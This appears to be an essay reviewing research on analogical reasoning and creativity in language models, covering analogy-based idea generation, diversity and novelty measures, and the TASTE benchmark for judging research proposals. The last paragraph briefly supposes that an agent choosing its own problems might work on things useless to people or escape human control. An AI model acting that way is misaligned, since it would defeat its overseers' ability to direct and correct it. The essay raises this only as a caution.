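Their argument about checking is stronger. They say models generate plausible hypotheses but don't test them against reality without added tools or human oversight. None of the experiments on analogy shows otherwise, since a model can match two cases perfectly and still copy across a false statement. Most of the evidence from inside the models also comes from artificial problems. Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs on a set of analogies in ordinary language, but only as a correlation. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that language models never represent relations apart from words, but these experiments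 don't trace how a model handles an analogy as rich as the one between water and heat.

### Completing an analogy and finding one

In nearly all these tests, a person supplied both cases or told the model to look for a shared rule. A high score therefore shows that a model can map one case onto another, but not that it would have thought of the comparison.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour puzzle. It first proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When given the story of the general before the puzzle, it produced the converging-rays solution and could identify what corresponded to what. But when two unrelated stories accompanied the general's, GPT-3 went back to the injection until the researchers prompted it to consider the stories. The students in the original experiments behaved in much the same way, although the GPT-3 test was an informal trial of a single model.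 GPT-3 had failed to use a story it could map, even with that story in its input. Once the story was no longer in the input, GPT-3 couldn't retrieve it, because it had no memory of earlier sessions.

The training data of newer models probably includes the stories of the general and the tumour many times, so a fair repeat of the experiment would need new pairs of stories. It should measure how much a hint improves the score, because a model that can complete every analogy but needs a hint to do so would be a poor source of new conjectures.

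Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* that no AI had yet spontaneously noticed a useful source for an analogy. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 1196 has since weakened that claim, because the proof used Markov chains and the prompt didn't suggest them, though the model may not have found them by analogy. Holyoak also objected that AI models don't choose their own problems, and a person chose problem 1196.

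## Research agents that use analogy to propose ideas

Users can tell a language model to look for analogies, so it matters less whether the model would do so unprompted. But a model asked repeatedly for ideas tends to return the same few. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) measured this on biomedical research problems in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*. When a problem had a famous solution, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, the models kept proposing it. Telling them to borrow from another field helped less than one might expect, because they kept choosing the same fields. The researchers designed a method that makes the model work out an analogy first.

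### From a problem to a borrowed method

The method prompts a language model twice. The model first lists the objects in the problem, their functions, and their relations, then chooses another field and pairs the objects with counterparts there. The instructions are to match objects by function, such as "delivers payload", rather than by properties such as "is liquid". In the second request, the model receives the problem and the analogy, and searches the other field for a real, published method that fits the shared relations, with instructions not to look for biomedical solutions.

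One of the problems concerned an implant that releases a cancer drug:

| Drug delivery (target) | Environmental engineering (source) |
|---|---|
| The implant | A leaking underground storage tank |
| The anticancer drug | The chemical that leaks out |
| Healthy tissue | Water supplies that need protection |

In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance that spreads through uneven material. The model proposed using software that predicts how pollution moves through groundwater. The candidate inference is that this software, once adapted, would also predict how the drug spreads.

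The method covers only retrieval, mapping and projection. Unlike SME, it doesn't score rival mappings. It also doesn't revise an analogy that fails or store a schema for later.

### Measuring diversity

Shen, Druckmann and Zou compared their method with two simpler prompts. The plain prompt just asked for solutions. The cross-field prompt had the model name another field and then find a solution there, without working out an analogy. They tried all three on 50 problems from published papers whose authors had borrowed an idea from another field. They first rewrote the problems to remove hints about that field. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each produced 50 solutions to every problem with each prompt.

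The main measure was the *Vendi Score*, which estimates how many different ideas a set really contains. A program turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar every pair of ideas is. If K is the table of similarities among n ideas, and λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two identical ideas score 1, and two completely unrelated ideas score 2. For two ideas with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

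The table gives the averages per problem for the three models' 150 solutions together:

| Prompt | Different fields named | Vendi Score of fields | Different solutions named | Vendi Score of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 | 2.6 | 86 | 5.8 |
| Cross-field | 7.9 | 2.8 | 99 | 8.3 |
| Analogy | 27.6 | 5.7 | 133 | 15.9 |

With the plain prompt, 150 answers therefore amounted to about six ideas. If each distinct idea independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 26% with six ideas and 56% with 16. This assumes that unusual ideas are as likely to work as obvious ones.

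The improvement also depended on the model. With the analogy prompt, Gemini named about 15 fields in 50 answers, up from about three with the cross-field prompt. GPT-5.2 named only 4.5, up from 3.6, but its solutions still became much more varied, so it must have found more methods within the same few fields.

### Measuring novelty

To measure novelty, Shen, Druckmann and Zou checked whether anyone had already applied the proposed method to the problem. For each idea, a language model wrote three search queries for a database of scientific papers. A program then selected the ten most relevant papers, and another model used them to judge whether the idea was new.

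| Model | Plain prompt | Cross-field prompt | Analogy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% new | 21.6% new | 50.4% new |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% new | 27.2% new | 58.8% new |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% new | 37.9% new | 68.8% new |

"New" means new to the problem, since the method must already exist in another field. The judge could also miss a relevant paper and label an old idea as new. Shen, Druckmann and Zou tested the judge on 98 research ideas about language processing that experts had rated. Its yes-or-no answers matched the experts' average rating for 63% of the ideas, which is modest, though two experts agreed only 57% of the time.

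Four biomedical AI researchers also compared 50 ideas from the analogy prompt with 50 from the cross-field prompt. They judged the analogical idea more novel in 78% of their votes, but considered only 67% of the analogical ideas reasonable, compared with 86% of the cross-field ideas. They agreed only slightly more than chance about which analogical ideas were reasonable. The model that rated the analogies also gave those from the analogy prompt higher ratings for originality but lower ratings for usefulness in solving the problem.

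Two of the human ratings bear on systematicity. The researchers agreed with the model's ranking 89% of the time when comparing how far apart the fields were, but only 60% of the time when comparing how meaningful the correspondences were. They also agreed with each other about meaningfulness less often than chance would predict, so the measure closest to structural quality was the least reliable.

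### Four ideas put into practice

Shen, Druckmann and Zou then implemented one promising idea for each of four more problems. They used a different search tool because the original models sometimes invented papers and code. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, wrote the programs with little human guidance.

| Task | Analogy and borrowed idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how individual cells respond to a chemical | Consumers react differently to the same economic policy, so treat the cells as a mixture of several groups | Error in the predicted range of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 when combined with a published model |
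| Predict which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver accepts a signal only if it stands out from the background noise | Scored 0.248 out of 1 on one accuracy measure, ahead of all 14 published methods, and was competitive on another |
| Isolate the influence of one half of a mouse's brain on the other | Local traffic hides the influence of one communication network on another, so use a statistical method, PCMCI, that allows for each system's own past | Correlation of 0.729 with the published method's results, and similar success at predicting behaviour (0.335 against 0.317) |
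| Predict the effects of short strands of DNA or RNA used as drugs | A chess piece's value depends on its square, so make a pattern's value depend on its position | Equalled or beat the best published result in 4 of 12 comparisons |

In the first result, which looks the most impressive, the mixture method alone reduced the error to 0.42 but was much worse than the published model at predicting the direction of the average response (0.08 against 0.47). Combining the two kept most of the published model's accuracy on direction, at 0.45. The problem statement had also asked for a way to model the full range of responses, which a mixture of groups provides. In the brain study, the uncertainty ranges for both predictions of behaviour included zero. The study's analogy may not have been the real origin of the method either, since PCMCI comes from climate research.

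Shen, Druckmann and Zou did not implement any ideas from the simpler prompts, so their results show that some analogical ideas work, but not whether they work more often than other ideas.

### From a chessboard to a strand of DNA

The chess analogy shows how much a borrowed idea may have to change. The drugs are strands of about 20 units, and their effects depend on which short patterns of units they contain and where. The researchers told the model that large programs overfitted by learning quirks of the small datasets, while other programs lost information about position.

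Chess programs often use a table that gives each piece a value for every square. A knight, for example, is worth more near the centre than in a corner. Values also change during the game, since a king should hide in the opening but become active in the endgame. A program can therefore keep two tables and blend them:

value = w × opening value + (1 − w) × endgame value

The weight w falls as the game goes on. The pieces correspond to patterns in the strand and the squares to positions, but a strand has no opening or endgame. The final program used distance from the middle instead:

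contribution = w × value near the ends + (1 − w) × value in the middle

Here w rises towards the ends of the strand. The program therefore kept the idea of blending two sets of values but replaced what controls the blend.

Shen, Druckmann and Zou tested this with a simple linear model on six datasets, each divided into training and test data in two ways. The model predicted the strands' measured effects better than the standard linear model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Adding counts of short sequences helped it equal or beat the best published result in four. Some of these margins were tiny, such as a correlation of 0.79 against 0.78, and on one dataset the model was far behind, at 0.23 against 0.42. Biologists have long used tables that score the units of a sequence by position, so researchers could have reached this idea without chess.

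### How varied the models' analogies are

The analogy prompt makes solutions more varied, but the analogies can be repetitive. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write sentences analogous to a given sentence or short story. They collected ten analogies for each, and another model grouped these by field. People who checked a sample of the groups agreed with 95% of them.

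One of the original sentences began "Don't judge a person". The models repeatedly used a few comparisons, such as books and quiet rivers. Even when the prompt asked for creative and diverse fields, the most varied model, Grok-4.5, used an average of only 3.5 fields in ten analogies.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues compared the answers using MAUVE, a measure on which 1 means two collections of text are statistically alike. Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, although some other pairs were less alike. Asking several models therefore does not guarantee variety.

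Shen, de Sousa and colleagues also tried to make the output of five small open models more varied. The table shows averages for one of them, Mistral-7B. The diversity score, from 0 to 1, weights meaning and wording equally. Another language model rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Diversity score | Fields in ten analogies | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.33 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Ask for creative and diverse fields | 0.50 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
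| Choose words more randomly, from the 20 most likely | 0.53 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Choose again when the model is uncertain about a word that names the field | 0.52 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| G2, which steers the model away from its earlier answers | 0.41 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Every method reduced quality at least a little. Choosing words more randomly raised the diversity score the most but hardly changed the number of fields, so much of the gain was probably in wording. Asking for diverse fields worked better for finding new sources. G2's quality rating was close to the minimum for all five models, so something may have gone wrong when Shen, de Sousa and colleagues reproduced the method.

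They suggest that these methods had limited success because the methods act on a model's final output, while the parts of the model that matter for analogy are often elsewhere. Their evidence is indirect, and comes from disturbing each model at different depths to find where its analogies became both varied and poor. In the Llama and Mistral models, the sensitive region was spread widely through the middle layers, but in Phi-4-mini it was at the very end.

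The two studies are consistent. A third prompt in the diversity study told models to keep the relational structure of the original sentence but use a completely different field. This prompt also increased variety, although it didn't ask for it directly. Shen, Druckmann and Zou's method goes further by making the model write the structure down. But GPT-5.2 still named fewer than five fields in 50 attempts, so an agent that needs many sources may have to keep a list of the fields it has used and exclude them.

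### New animals and stories from proportions

Analogical proportions offer a more controlled way to produce new items, because the agent calculates the fourth item from three others. In their 2024 study, Afantenos and colleagues applied this to a database of 101 animals. One calculation used a sea snake, a frog and an aardvark:

| | Hair | Lays eggs | Produces milk | Venomous | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
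| Sea snake (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frog (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Aardvark (c) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result (d) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sea snake and the frog differ only in that the frog lays eggs, so applying the same change to the aardvark gives an aardvark that lays eggs. The platypus is a real animal that fits this description, since it has hair, lays eggs and produces milk.

Afantenos and colleagues scored the method by the share of its descriptions that matched an animal in the database. The share was 60% with these five features and 23% with 16. This score measures plausibility more than novelty, since a description that matches a known animal isn't new. Matches are also easy to find with five yes-or-no features, which allow only 32 descriptions. The other 40% all count as failures, though they might include real animals missing from the database and useful inventions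 as well as impossible animals.

In a later study, Afantenos and colleagues used proportions to write prompts for the chatbot Llama 3. Each prompt asked for the same short story, about a passenger on public transport who notices a fly on another man's neck, but specified which of ten emotions the story should convey. They started with 100 combinations of emotions, most with only a few. They then chose pairs in which the second combination kept every emotion in the first and added at least one more, and applied the same change to other combinations. This produced about 150 combinations, which they used in the prompts.

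They measured novelty with the *Hellinger distance*. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of item i in the original set and in the new one, then

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The Hellinger distance is 0 if the two sets are distributed identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the combinations of emotions, it was 0.86. For the stories, it was 0.39 when the researchers compared two-word phrases and 0.77 when they compared four-word phrases. The researchers also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.68. However, a Hellinger distance of 0.86 implies a divergence of at least 2.7, so they must have calculated the two figures differently.

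A high distance shows only that the new set differs from the old one. Random combinations would score 1 if they avoided all the original ones, so the measure can't show that analogy did better than chance. The stories are even harder to interpret. When Afantenos and colleagues gave Llama 3 the same prompt many times, its wording varied so much that they could not tell how much novelty the new prompts had added.

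### Choosing which ideas to pursue

An agent with many varied ideas still has to decide which ones to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and a model has to pick that proposal.

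The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than guessing, and most other models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

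Small differences in accuracy matter when an agent has to choose repeatedly. If it holds a knockout contest among eight proposals, the best one has to win three comparisons. It does so 22% of the time if each comparison is 60% reliable and 46% of the time if each is 77% reliable, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. Real contests would be harder, because the test includes only pairs with a clear difference.

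Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the models' mistakes. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. With more thinking, Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

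The researchers' choices are also an imperfect standard. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether a model shares experts' preferences, not whether it can recognise research that will succeed. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

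Choosing among ideas is much easier when a program can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a computer can verify. An agent working on a proof can discard hundreds of poor ideas and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. The chess idea could also be tested automatically, because the datasets recorded what each strand did. But an agent can't test a safety proposal this way if it concerns the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet.

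A checker can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that the theorem is interesting, and a method that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in a laboratory. But a checker lets an agent benefit from unreliable ideas, as long as testing them takes few resources. Without a checker, a wider range of analogies also produces more bad ideas for an unreliable judge to sort through.

### Creative products and creative agents

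Whether these systems are creative depends partly on the definition. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish two senses. *Functionalist* creativity requires only that the product be new, surprising and valuable. *Ontological* creativity also depends on how the product came about, including the creator's motives and relationship with others.

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that AI agents already have functionalist creativity, but only in Boden's combinational and exploratory forms. The chess idea is combinational, since it joins two familiar things. They think transformational creativity is beyond current agents because a language model predicts what people are likely to write, and so stays within existing ways of thinking. They think an agent that writes its own tools has the same limit, because the same model writes the tools.

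That argument is weaker than it looks. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from human patterns, and developers now train models extensively by rewarding correct answers. Their paper appeared in April 2026, six months before OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz described as inventing a completely new code. It is debatable whether the proof counts as transformational, and Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that a systematic test for transformational creativity may be impossible.

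They find three things missing from agents in the ontological sense. Agents have no interest of their own in a problem, their underlying model doesn't learn from experience after training, and they don't act on intentions. The work on biomedical problems illustrates the lack of interest, because people chose the problems and told the models to use analogies. An agent could partly make up for the lack of learning by saving the schema behind a successful analogy and reading it later, although the underlying model would be unchanged.

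Agents can generate an idea, evaluate it and try again, which is part of what psychologists describe as a creative process. They can also respond to one another's work. Franceschelli and Musolesi favour making agents more creative in the functionalist sense, because more original output could complement human work instead of replacing it. They are more cautious about giving agents interests of their own, because an agent that chose problems for its own enjoyment might work on something useless to people or escape human control.
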